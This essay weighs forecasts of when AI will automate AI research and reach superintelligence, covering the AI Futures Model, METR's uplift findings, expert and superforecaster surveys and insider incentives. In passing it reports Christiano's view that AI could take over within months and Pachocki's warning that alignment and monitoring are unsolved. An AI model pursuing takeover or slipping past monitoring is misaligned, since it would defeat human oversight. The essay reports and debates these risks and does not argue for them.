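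He also argued that even if staff always exaggerate, the doubling time should be about right unless the exaggeration has grown. It may well have grown. If the first group answered accurately and the second reported twice the true figure, uplift rose from 1.25 to 2, so the amount above 1 doubled twice in seven months instead of 3.6 times.

The starting value is just as uncertain. METR's follow-up trial with programmers suggested an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, a range METR thought was too low. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as a lower bound. With that value and his other medians, the Automated Coder arrives in the spring of 2030, two years later than with an uplift of 2.

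A reader of the August update raised a more basic objection. An AI that makes programmers 20 times as fast might still be useless without them, in which case a company would have no reason to let them go. In the full model, the share of coding tasks that AI can do rises until it can do all of them, because its authors find it unrealistic that people would keep an edge at some tasks forever. They may be right, but this is an assumption about the last few tasks, and measuring average speed can't confirm it.

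Kokotajlo was struck that time horizon, uplift and revenue all gave nearly the same date, but this agreement is weaker support than it sounds. The same people guessed the settings for all three, and Lifland chose his uplift settings after seeing the result of the simple uplift calculation. All three also feed into the same model, with the same projections of chips and staff, so a mistake in the model or its projections would affect every date.

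### How the forecast moved

The project became famous in April 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027. The scenario wasn't meant as the most likely course of events overall. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by a co-author of the scenario, describes it as roughly what the fastest fifth of outcomes might look like. Kokotajlo thought 2027 was the single most likely year for an intelligence explosion, but his median was 2028.

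The medians for automated coding have moved as follows. The 2025 figures are for a slightly harder milestone than the Automated Coder.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2030 |
| Turn of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

**The delay at the turn of 2026** came mostly from repairs to the model. With Lifland's median settings, the old model gave January 2027 and the new one December 2031. About two of those five years came from giving partly automated research a smaller effect. The old model did not account for discoveries getting harder to make, and it contained a bug. Projecting slower growth in chips and staff added a year, counting the chips that experiments need added another, and re-estimating other settings added the last. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last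 technology humanity ever builds’* quoted Kokotajlo's explanation that things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario, but the project said in its post that better modelling had changed its views more than new evidence had.

In April 2026, Kokotajlo's forecast changed mostly because of new evidence. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) cites METR's revised chart and the long horizons of new models, which led Kokotajlo to cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the horizon an Automated Coder needs from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, lowering that requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months, and the new requirement is his judgement of what is enough, not a measurement.

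The August update moved the dates only slightly for Lifland and by several months for Kokotajlo. It also estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario. At 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. An earlier version of this comparison gave 65%, and the blog Second Thoughts pointed out that benchmark scores and data-centre construction had raised that figure considerably. Uplift, which matters more for the forecast, was at only 17% of what the scenario predicted. Someone on the project's side replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario's prediction.

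**The November forecast** followed METR's report on Anthropic, from which Lifland and colleagues inferred a speed-up of 1.7. Even under Kokotajlo's August settings, the most aggressive of the three authors', that speed-up had less than a 4% chance. All the authors now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo had given that milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, and Lifland's median was about 2030.

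They checked the new forecast in several ways:

| What they extrapolated | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Research taste, at its recent rate of improvement | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift in research labour, as staff report it | Mid-2028 |
| The share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| The uplift that each extra ECI point brings | July or December 2027 |
| The full model, using only simulations that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

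To get February 2027, the forecasters kept only the simulations that matched the speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026. This is a sensible way to learn from new data if the model is sound and only its settings were off. But that speed-up had less than a 4% chance under the model, so the model itself may be wrong, and if it is, the few simulations that matched deserve no special trust. The forecasters looked for faults in the model but reached no strong conclusion. When they also required a speed-up of only 1.2 in May 2026, the date moved later.

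The 1.7 is uncertain too. METR's range runs from 1.3 to 3, and crediting AI with 80% of the acceleration at each end gives speed-ups of about 1.2 and 2.4. According to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which do not include choosing good research directions.

### Responsive or fragile?

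These movements may reflect careful forecasting. The authors said in advance that they would revise in both directions, did so, and published their reasons each time. Their stated uncertainty also allowed for large changes. In August, Lifland's 80% interval for the Automated Coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070. A forecaster that uncertain should move their date by several years when good evidence appears, and would be harder to trust if it never moved.

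The less flattering explanation is that the model gives precise dates for something its authors can't yet predict. In 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal objected that people shouldn't act on a model's results unless it has a strong conceptual justification or a record of fitting data, and that this one had neither. The physicist declined to offer an alternative forecast, saying that any would encourage overconfidence. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* replies that the authors never asked anyone to trust the model completely and that they also use other evidence.

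The delay at the turn of 2026 supports titotal, because correcting an equation can move a date by years without any change in the world. The change in April looks much more like a response to new evidence. The change in November is harder to judge. Suppose a forecaster gave a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a 15% chance in August and a 55% chance in November. By Bayes' theorem, that increase is justified only if the new evidence is about seven times as likely if the milestone is coming in 2027 as if it isn't. METR's report deserves a lot of weight because it came from people who had seen Anthropic's internal data, but it is doubtful that it deserves that much, given METR's wide range and the redacted evidence.

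Mowshowitz complains instead that the forecasters moved too late. Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months that their research was speeding up, and he asks what people had expected METR to find. But he also worries that some are now overreacting, and he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Many people were surprised, though. Mowshowitz notes elsewhere that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

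Sarma and colleagues recommend that independent researchers test influential models of this kind and compare their predictions with what happens. The November forecast is unusually easy to test because it covers only the next 13 months.

### Where later dates come from

Kwa built a simpler model in February 2026, with eight settings instead of 33. It does without time horizons altogether and tracks *f*, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do:

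f = 1 / (1 + (E₀/E)^v)

Here E is effective compute, E₀ is the level at which AI can do half the tasks, and *v* is how quickly automation rises with effective compute. People do only the remaining 1 − f of the tasks, so research labour speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − f).

A rough calculation shows where the model's date comes from. Suppose *f* is one third in January 2026, which is inside Kwa's range, and *v* is also one third. For *f* to reach 99%, the ratio of automated to unautomated tasks has to rise from 0.5 to 99, a factor of 198, so E has to grow by a factor of 198³, or nearly eight million. In Kwa's model, chips grow 2.6-fold a year and methods improve fivefold, so E grows thirteenfold a year. At that rate, the required growth takes just over six years, which gives a date of early 2032. The full model, in which automation speeds up research and the growth in chips eventually slows,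 has a median date in the middle of that year.

Kwa's model differs from the AI Futures Model mainly in how it treats the last few research tasks. It assumes AI never does all the research, so even when AI does 99% of it, people are still the bottleneck and labour is at most 100 times as fast. In the AI Futures Model, AI replaces people entirely, and its research taste can then rise far above theirs. Kwa chose the cautious assumption deliberately, but still thinks any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone slows it down.

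Recent evidence suggests that Kwa's assumptions may be too cautious. Cotra estimates that AI would have to make research labour at least four times as fast to double overall progress, which corresponds to an *f* of 75%. In the rough calculation above, *f* doesn't reach 75% until early 2028. Either automation is more than a year ahead of that calculation, or AI caused less of Anthropic's acceleration than METR thinks.

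**Computing power** could delay matters much more. Economists use a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ, for how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of another. Suppose AI provides 100 times as much research labour while the supply of chips for experiments stays the same, and both inputs start with equal weight:

| σ | Research output rises by a factor of |
|---|---|
| 2 | 30 |
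| 1 (Kwa's model) | 10 |
| 0.87 (median in the AI Futures Model) | 7 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| Close to 0 | 1 |

If σ, the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power, is close to 0, then having a hundred times as many researchers would add almost no progress until new data centres were built. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated σ from data on AI companies' research computing and wages. In the basic version of its model, labour and chips are strong substitutes, but in a version that allows for experiments growing along with the best AI models, σ is about 0.

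The two answers rest on different views of which experiments matter. A company with a million AI researchers can keep them all usefully busy if they can test ideas on small models and trust the results to hold for large ones. But if an idea has to be tried at nearly full size, the company can run only a handful of trials, however many good ideas it has. Laboratories must know a good deal about which view is closer to the truth, but they haven't published it. Researchers still set the problem aside. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, models how AI labour replaces human labour but explicitly leaves out shortages of chips for training and experiments.

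**Waiting time** is a separate limit, because extra chips can't always make one long training run finish sooner. Kokotajlo said in December 2025 that chips were the bottleneck in the model and that he wanted to think more about such delays. The August version added the time needed to train a new model with improved methods, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. In his own forecast, Brendan Halstead, the third author, also gave a 25% chance that some unknown delay would make it take at least six months to get from the Automated Coder to AI that matches top experts at virtually everything.

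AI may also improve more slowly at real work than on benchmarks. Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. ECI scores imply a horizon 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure. That gap is only five doublings, or 20 months if each takes four months. The growth rate affects the date far more. Getting from 16 minutes to a working year takes about 13 doublings, which is a little over four years if each takes four months and nearly 13 years if each takes a year. The slow growth at OpenAI between June and October suggests the longer wait, though a few months of data are too little to establish the growth rate for the next decade.

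Naam also cites two economists, Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the recent acceleration. They differ from the November forecast only in how much of the acceleration they attribute to AI. If AI caused 20% of a doubling instead of 80%, it sped up progress by a factor of 1.15 instead of 1.7, which is not far from what the August model predicted. Epoch AI found that two straight lines, the later one steeper, fitted most of its measures of AI progress better than any other curve it tried. Extending the steeper line gives a later date than assuming it will keep getting steeper.

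**Slow adoption** delays AI's effects but not its development, so it is compatible with all of these models. A forecast that readers discussed on Astral Codex Ten estimated the two separately. It gave a 25% chance that by 2027 AI would be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and, if so, a 50% chance that it would be doing half of those jobs within ten years. Multiplying these gives a one-in-eight chance that both happen, but one reader took the forecast to mean that employment should start to collapse in 2027 or 2028.

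## Weighing surveys, forecasting crowds and laboratory insiders

Few people could check the 33 settings of the AI Futures Model, let alone improve them. Everyone else has to rely partly on other people's estimates of when superintelligence will arrive. Thousands of AI researchers have answered surveys, but most have little practice at forecasting. Some forecasters have an excellent record on world events but know less about AI. Staff at the frontier laboratories have seen the unreleased models, but many own shares in their employers.

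### What researchers and forecasters expect

Grace and colleagues ran the largest survey of AI researchers in October 2023. They contacted people who had published at one of six leading AI venues in the previous year, and 2,778 took part. For each milestone, respondents gave three years and a probability for each. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The averaged curve gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047.

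A similar survey a year earlier had put the 50% point at 2060, so the forecast date moved 13 years earlier. The dates for 32 specific tasks moved only one year earlier on average. Respondents seem not to have worked out the long-range date from the nearer milestones. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out between the two surveys, and a general sense that AI was moving fast may have influenced them more.

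The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has more recent figures. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the institute's panel, LEAP, whose 339 experts include highly cited AI scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at frontier laboratories. About 60 superforecasters answer the same questions. Most of them earned that title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a US government tournament on world events.

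In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts and superforecasters when AGI would arrive. It defined AGI as a commercial AI system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives a median date of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

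Those dates apply only if AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. The overall probability of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and it doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because they combine the medians of separate answers. The panel was also forecasting when most of its members would *agree* that AGI exists, which could be some time after it is built.

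Other groups expect human-level AI much sooner. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey of 421 people, most of whom heard about it through the AI Digest newsletter or its posts on X. Half expected machines to be better and cheaper than people at every task by 2030, which is 17 years earlier than the date in Grace and colleagues' survey for almost the same milestone. These respondents answered later, when AI was better, but people who follow such a newsletter probably also took short timelines more seriously to begin with.

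The expected wait for AGI has also shrunk on Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from anyone who enters one. Sarma and colleagues say it fell from 50 years to about five, even for a version of the question that requires robotics. But a Metaculus forecast can come from very few people. The median forecast for when AI working alone will settle one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics was December 2035. Only 17 people had contributed to it (Metaculus, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability*, 2024).

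None of these milestones is superintelligence, which Müller and Bostrom asked about in a survey in 2012 and 2013. Of the 549 people they invited, 170 replied. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of reaching human level, and a 75% chance within 30 years. The 30-year figure was 90% among people who had attended conferences on AGI and 50% among the most cited AI researchers.

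Even a carefully designed panel can produce a misleading number. Experts estimated what share of their panel would say in 2030 that AI progress best matched a "rapid" scenario, the one closest to what laboratory leaders predict. They answered 23%, which Murphy and colleagues reported as a 23% chance that progress by 2030 would best match that scenario. But an expert who was certain that progress would be moderate, and expected 23% of the panel to call it rapid, would have given the same answer. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* discussed the mistake, and the institute revised its report.

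### How their forecasts turned out

In 2022 the institute ran a tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters predicted developments in AI, climate technology, weapons and other fields. By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. On AI, both groups had given low probabilities to what happened:

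| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, an exam in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

A general acceleration in AI would raise all four results, so it is fairer to say that the superforecasters made one large mistake about the pace of AI than four separate ones. Multiplying their figures gives a chance of about one in 32,000 that all four would happen, which understates the chance they implied because it treats the results as unrelated. The superforecasters were not pessimistic about all technology, since both groups expected green hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did.

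The panel's more recent forecasts also look too slow. In the spring of 2026, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year the best AI model would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take people 3.4 hours. The best figure when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos.

AI's progress in mathematics surprised people even more. In 2023, respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey expected it to be 27 years before AI could solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In late 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), LEAP experts gave a 20% chance that AI would solve one of the prize problems, or substantially help to, by 2030. A Metaculus forecast shown on isinlor's *Next Millenium Prize Problem solved by AI*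 (2020) put the next solution, by a human or a machine, at September 2031. By the end of November 2026, AI had helped to settle two of the prize problems.

The official scores may not reflect this. LEAP's question requires the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, to accept the solution, and the institute waits at least two years after publication before doing so. The Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* explains that Dan Mayland gave only a 2% chance for 2027 because of this rule. He will almost certainly get a good score, although AI did the work in 2026. Some of the panel's low probabilities may therefore come from careful reading of the rules more than from doubts about AI.

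AI Digest readers did better. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were almost exactly right on two of five benchmarks, FrontierMath and a test of machine-learning research. They were somewhat too high on a programming benchmark and too low on two others. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion.

Their short-range accuracy is not a good reason to trust their date of 2030, because accurate short-range forecasters do not share a view of the long-range future. Epoch AI found that respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than those who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with what people believed about the risks facing humanity by 2100.

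One reason is that people can agree about how benchmark scores will change but disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is decades away. Someone with that view can still correctly predict that scores will rise rapidly, because they think the scores are weak evidence of how close AGI is.

Suppose one theory predicts superintelligence in 2030 and another in 2060, and we think they're equally likely to be right. The first gives a 50% chance that some benchmark reaches a certain score next year, and the second gives 45%. If it does, our confidence in the first theory rises from 50% to less than 53%. Five independent results of this kind would raise it only to about 63%. These numbers are invented, but they show how a theory could predict benchmark results very well and still be wrong about superintelligence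 by decades.

Nobody has a record of predicting superintelligence, because nobody has ever seen an AI become superintelligent. A weather forecaster, by contrast, can check a hundred forecasts of rain against a hundred days. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better than a simple formula that extended existing trends. Such a formula works well while a trend lasts, but we can't use it to work out where on the trend superintelligence begins.

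### What insiders know

In January 2025 Demis Hassabis said that Google DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were close to solving a Millennium Prize problem, perhaps within a year or a year and a half. Many LEAP panellists who gave high probabilities treated this as strong evidence. Those who gave low probabilities mostly ignored it or dismissed it as a corporate pronouncement. One expert instead cited the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about the problems.

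OpenAI announced its proof about the equations of fluid flow in September 2026, 20 months after Hassabis spoke. Hassabis was about two months too early and was wrong about which company would do it, but he was much closer than the president of the Clay Institute, who had no AI company to promote. Mayland, who had to decide whether Hassabis was "a serious person", gave a 40% chance for 2030, twice the panel's median.

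Laboratory staff know which unreleased models exist, how test scores are rising inside the company, which experiments failed and what the company plans to try next. This knowledge is more useful the further the unreleased models are ahead of the public ones. *AI Timelines and National Security* (Kannegieter, 2024) quotes Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, as saying in 2024 that the models in its laboratories were not far ahead of the free public ones. If so, insiders then knew little about AI's abilities that a customer could not find out. By November 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic had clearly better models in-house than they had released, and their staff's opinions had become more informative.

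But someone can know what a company's models can do without knowing how far those models are from superintelligence. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. Outsiders may also overrate inside information, since experiments suggest that people give a fact more weight when they believe it is secret.

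### What may bias them

Caruso (2026), in *Frontier Watch*, argues that the people with the most money at stake are the worst placed to say when superintelligence will arrive. The strongest example is Masayoshi Son, head of the investment company SoftBank. In 2024 Son said superintelligence was about ten years away. By mid-2026 he said about two, explaining that he had deliberately overstated the first figure. Meanwhile, SoftBank was circulating a pitch to investors that relied on superintelligence. Caruso discloses that he has an interest too, since his company sells analysis based on a competing index of how near superintelligence is.

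Employees also have incentives to exaggerate. Their shares are worth more if investors believe the company is close to building something historic, and the same belief helps the company hire researchers who could work anywhere. Confidentiality makes exaggeration easier, since an employee can hint at an amazing result without having to show it.

Insiders as a group can be too confident even if none of them exaggerates. In a hypothetical field of 10,000 researchers, 2,000 believe superintelligence is near and 8,000 don't. Believers are keener to work at a frontier laboratory, so 5% join one, compared with 1% of the others. The laboratories then employ 100 believers and 80 others. More than half of their researchers think superintelligence is near, compared with a fifth of the field, even though none has learned anything new since joining.

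Laboratories can also have an incentive to understate their progress. A laboratory may want investors to think its models are close to a breakthrough, but regulators to think they are safely below a dangerous one. Anthropic's public risk report in August 2026, for instance, put the speed-up from AI below the level that triggers an early warning under its own policy. That may have been an honest estimate, but any bias in such a report would more likely understate progress than overstate it. We therefore need to know whom a company is addressing before we can guess which way its statement might be wrong.

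### Interviews with 25 researchers

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how laboratory and academic researchers differ. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier laboratories, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and the rest worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

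Twenty of the 25 interviewees considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Many thought it would make every other risk arrive sooner. Seventeen expected companies to increasingly keep their best coding and research AI to themselves. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself, though 16 interviews included doubts that this would lead to explosive growth.

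These figures do not show that 80% of AI researchers hold such a view. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only 25 took part. They found some participants by searching for papers on "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", and others through their own contacts and participants' recommendations. They looked for people who disagreed, but people who think the subject is silly would be less likely to write about it or spend an hour discussing it. One doctoral student said that most AI researchers don't even think about the problem. Field alone developed the themes for analysing the interviews, and Claude sorted many of the answers into categories, so there was no second person's judgement to compare with Field's.

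Laboratory researchers mostly saw a fairly clear path to automating AI research through gradual improvements, while academics more often thought automation would need new ideas. For example, one doctoral student doubted that language models could come up with an idea that changes a field, partly because nobody can reliably recognise such an idea in advance.

The participants had several explanations for the divide. A former laboratory researcher said that people inside the laboratories had repeatedly seen sceptical arguments fail. Others pointed out that "deep believers" leave universities to join laboratories, and that companies have to impress investors. On the academic side, one participant said that universities reward criticism, and another said that anyone who brings up the idea of an intelligence explosion risks looking like a crackpot. If these accounts are right, laboratory staff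 may expect superintelligence too soon and academics too late, and the average of their forecasts won't necessarily be correct.

The LEAP panel shows much less of a divide, with Murphy and colleagues finding only small differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. LEAP's industry group includes people from outside the frontier laboratories, which may hide a difference. People may also sound further apart in an interview than when they have to write down a number.

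### People who left, and statements against interest

Former staff seem well placed to judge, because they have seen inside a laboratory and no longer have to please an employer. In Field and colleagues' study, the four people who had left laboratories had mixed views on how clear the path to automated research was. A sample of four is weak evidence, but it suggests that the confidence of current staff doesn't come entirely from what they have seen.

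Insiders who leave a laboratory can trade one incentive for another. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, published a book-length argument that AGI would arrive as soon as 2027. Kannegieter pointed out that Aschenbrenner was also raising money for an investment fund based on that idea. This was a fair reason for caution, but Kannegieter's technical objections have held up badly. He wrote that language models could not reason, and two years later they were helping to prove famous conjectures. Aschenbrenner's forecast cannot be checked for another year.

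Daniel Kokotajlo's departure is more persuasive. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose his shares as a result. That is good evidence that he was sincere, but not that he was right. Former staff's knowledge also goes out of date. Kokotajlo never worked with the internal models of 2026, and he moved his forecast earlier that November mainly because of METR's report. Paul Christiano, another former OpenAI researcher, also gave new predictions after the report. Mowshowitz says that Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to 12 months and that he wants a pause.

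A statement carries more weight if it could harm the speaker. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common and called for mandatory safety rules, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. Slower development and stricter rules could cost OpenAI a lot of money.

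However, a warning that AI is dangerously powerful also advertises it, and a slowdown that everyone joins would hold back OpenAI's competitors as well. Kahn notes that Pachocki also gave a reason to keep going: the world needs smarter models for its defence. Altman told Axios that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody". Four days later, he told the same reporter that there had never been a better time to start a company. The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of ‘sobering’ AI* remarks that OpenAI needs people to believe both statements.

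Pachocki's warning was also mainly about safety. Someone could accept all of it and still think superintelligence is 15 years away. The part most relevant to timing is his remark that the core challenge in automating AI research is not "getting there". This remark does not go against OpenAI's interest, since it implies that the company will succeed.

### Insider forecasts, graded

Murphy and colleagues note that laboratory leaders have predicted human-level or superhuman AI by dates between 2026 and 2029. The first of those dates have now arrived, so we can compare some of the forecasts with events:

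| Forecast | Result by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amodei, October 2024: "powerful AI" could come as early as 2026 | Not here, but the forecast allowed for a much later date |
| Amodei, January 2025: by 2026 or 2027, AI will be better than almost all people at almost everything | Not met, with a year left |
| Altman, October 2025: an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 | Met, according to OpenAI |
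| Altman, October 2025: a true AI researcher by March 2028 | Not due yet |

**Amodei's forecasts** vary in how easily they could be proved wrong. In the October 2024 essay, Anthropic's chief executive described powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and able to work alone on tasks lasting days or weeks. The best models of 2026 arguably meet the first requirement in mathematics, but they still fell short on real work in METR's and Epoch AI's tests, so powerful AI in this sense has not arrived in any public form. That doesn't make Amodei wrong, because he said only that it "could come as early as 2026", which is compatible with almost any date after 2025.

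Amodei's January 2025 forecast can be proved wrong because it is about what *will* happen and has a deadline. He will have been wrong if, at the end of 2027, AI is still worse than most people at several common kinds of mental work. Anthropic made a narrower forecast in March 2025, when it told the US government that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, and we will know within months whether that was right.

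OpenAI's forecast of a **research intern** is the only one in the table that anyone has declared met. Altman announced the goal in a livestream on 28 October 2025, and Harvey (2025) reported it as an "intern-level research assistant" in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*. On the same day, OpenAI completed a restructuring that made it easier to raise money (*Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028*).

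On 6 September 2026 OpenAI said it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern, "according to our measurements". Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that the company had set the goal, defined it, taken the measurements and judged the result itself.

The announcement is still believable, because the definition covers only well-defined tasks under human direction. OpenAI's agents often needed help even when they succeeded, but human interns need help too. A bigger weakness is that OpenAI didn't give a pass mark, such as the share of three-day tasks the system had to complete.

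An outside body could have run a fair test, for example by giving the system and human interns the same 50 three-day research tasks with equal supervision. Researchers from other organisations could then have marked the results without knowing who produced them. Even a clear pass would be weak evidence of Altman's skill as a forecaster, because OpenAI could put more money and staff into the project if it was running late. OpenAI has much less control over when AI will greatly exceed people at everything.

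### How far a statement should move an estimate

Bayes' theorem gives a way to combine what people say with what we already believe. We have to compare how likely someone would be to make a statement if it were true with how likely they would be to make it anyway. The rule is

new odds = old odds × (chance of the statement if true ÷ chance of the statement if false)

Suppose a reader gives a 20% chance that superintelligence is near, meaning within five years. The odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Two people then tell her that it is near. One is a chief executive who is raising money, and the other is a senior researcher who has given up valuable shares in order to speak freely. All the numbers are invented:

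| Who says it is near | Chance of saying so if it is near | Chance of saying so if it isn't | Ratio | Her new estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chief executive | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 27% |
| The researcher | 30% | 5% | 6 | 60% |

Each row starts again from 20%, or odds of 0.25. For the chief executive, 0.25 × 1.5 gives odds of 0.375, or about 27%. For the researcher, 0.25 × 6 gives odds of 1.5, or 60%. The researcher is less likely to speak whether or not there is something real to report, because speaking has serious personal consequences. But those consequences deter people far more when they have nothing real to report, which is why the statement is such strong evidence.

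She would learn much more from the chief executive if he stopped saying it, because doubts about a product from the person selling it deserve close attention. The chance that he doesn't say it is 10% if superintelligence is near and 40% if it isn't, a ratio of 0.25, so his silence would lower her estimate from 20% to about 6%.

Sincerity affects only part of the ratio. An honest employee who works on billing and doesn't know what the research models can do is equally likely to say that superintelligence is near whether it is or not. The ratio is then 1, so her statement gives the reader no reason to change their estimate. To be informative, an insider needs access to evidence that would look different in the two cases. A researcher who had seen AI plan and run successful research programmes alone would have such evidence, but one who had only seen it write code faster might not.

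Wording also affects the ratio. People can say "Superintelligence could come as early as next year" almost as easily when it is 20 years away as when it is close. It is much riskier to say "Our model will pass this test, marked by these outsiders, by June" when they know the model is far from passing. Past behaviour affects the ratio too. By Caruso's account, Musk has kept roughly the same definition of AGI and moved the date from 2025 to 2026. If a person says "next year" every year, we learn almost nothing when they say it again. Ten executives who agree deserve less than ten times the weight of one, since their opinions are far from independent.

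The ratio also helps explain why METR's report moved people more than the laboratories' own statements. A laboratory might well announce that its research was speeding up even if the effect was small. METR, which took no payment, had seen the internal data and could have reported no acceleration. If the chief executive's claim had already brought our reader to 27%, and she thought METR's report was three times as likely if superintelligence was near as if it was not, her estimate should have risen to about 53%. If she had been sure that METR would find an acceleration in either case, her estimate should have stayed at 27%.

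## Deciding how much weight one's own partial view deserves

Most people who consult forecasts of superintelligence also have some evidence of their own. They use AI at work, build it, regulate it, or read about it every day. They have to decide how much weight to give that evidence relative to the opinions of people who may know more, or may know different things.

### What each observer sees

A researcher at a frontier laboratory has inside knowledge mostly of their own team's work and knows little about what rival companies are developing. Even METR's staff, who had much broader access at Anthropic, kept changing their minds about what was holding research back.

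A user knows how well released models do one kind of work. A mathematician who has studied the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and a ward manager whose chatbot keeps getting the nurses' rota wrong could both describe the AI of 2026 accurately, yet have opposite ideas of how near superintelligence is. Users can also misjudge how AI affects their own work, as the programmers in METR's 2025 trial did when they thought it had sped them up.

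An official in California can read companies' confidential risk summaries but, without the test data, can't easily tell whether their conclusions are right.

The outside reader has the broadest view, because they can search for announcements, leaks, test results and forecasts from every company. This view is also the most heavily filtered, since a reader hears about the conjecture that AI proved but seldom about the forty it failed to prove.

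We can't assume these errors cancel out. Someone who knows only the public models will tend to underestimate how capable AI is, and someone who knows only the announcements will tend to overestimate it, but the two mistakes need not be equally large.

### Experts who misjudged their own field

In 1901 Wilbur Wright probably knew as much about flying machines as anyone alive. He and his brother Orville had spent the summer testing a glider that produced far less lift than they had calculated from published tables. Wilbur admitted in a 1908 speech that he had told Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers then built a wind tunnel, used it to measure the lift of wings more accurately, and flew in December 1903.

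The physicist Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, said in September 1933 that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking moonshine. He was thinking of experiments that fired particles at atoms, which used much more energy than they released because nearly all the particles missed. Leo Szilard, another physicist, read a report of the speech and soon thought of a way round the problem. If an atom hit by one neutron released two, the reaction could keep itself going. Physicists in Chicago started the first nuclear reactor nine years after Rutherford spoke.

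Both men had excellent evidence about the methods they had tried, but they mistakenly treated it as evidence about methods that nobody had tried yet. Any argument that today's AI is a dead end has the same weakness.

These stories are popular with people who expect superintelligence soon, but experts also predict advances too early. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, president of a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that people would learn to release energy from controlled nuclear fusion within two decades. Nobody had managed it by 1975.

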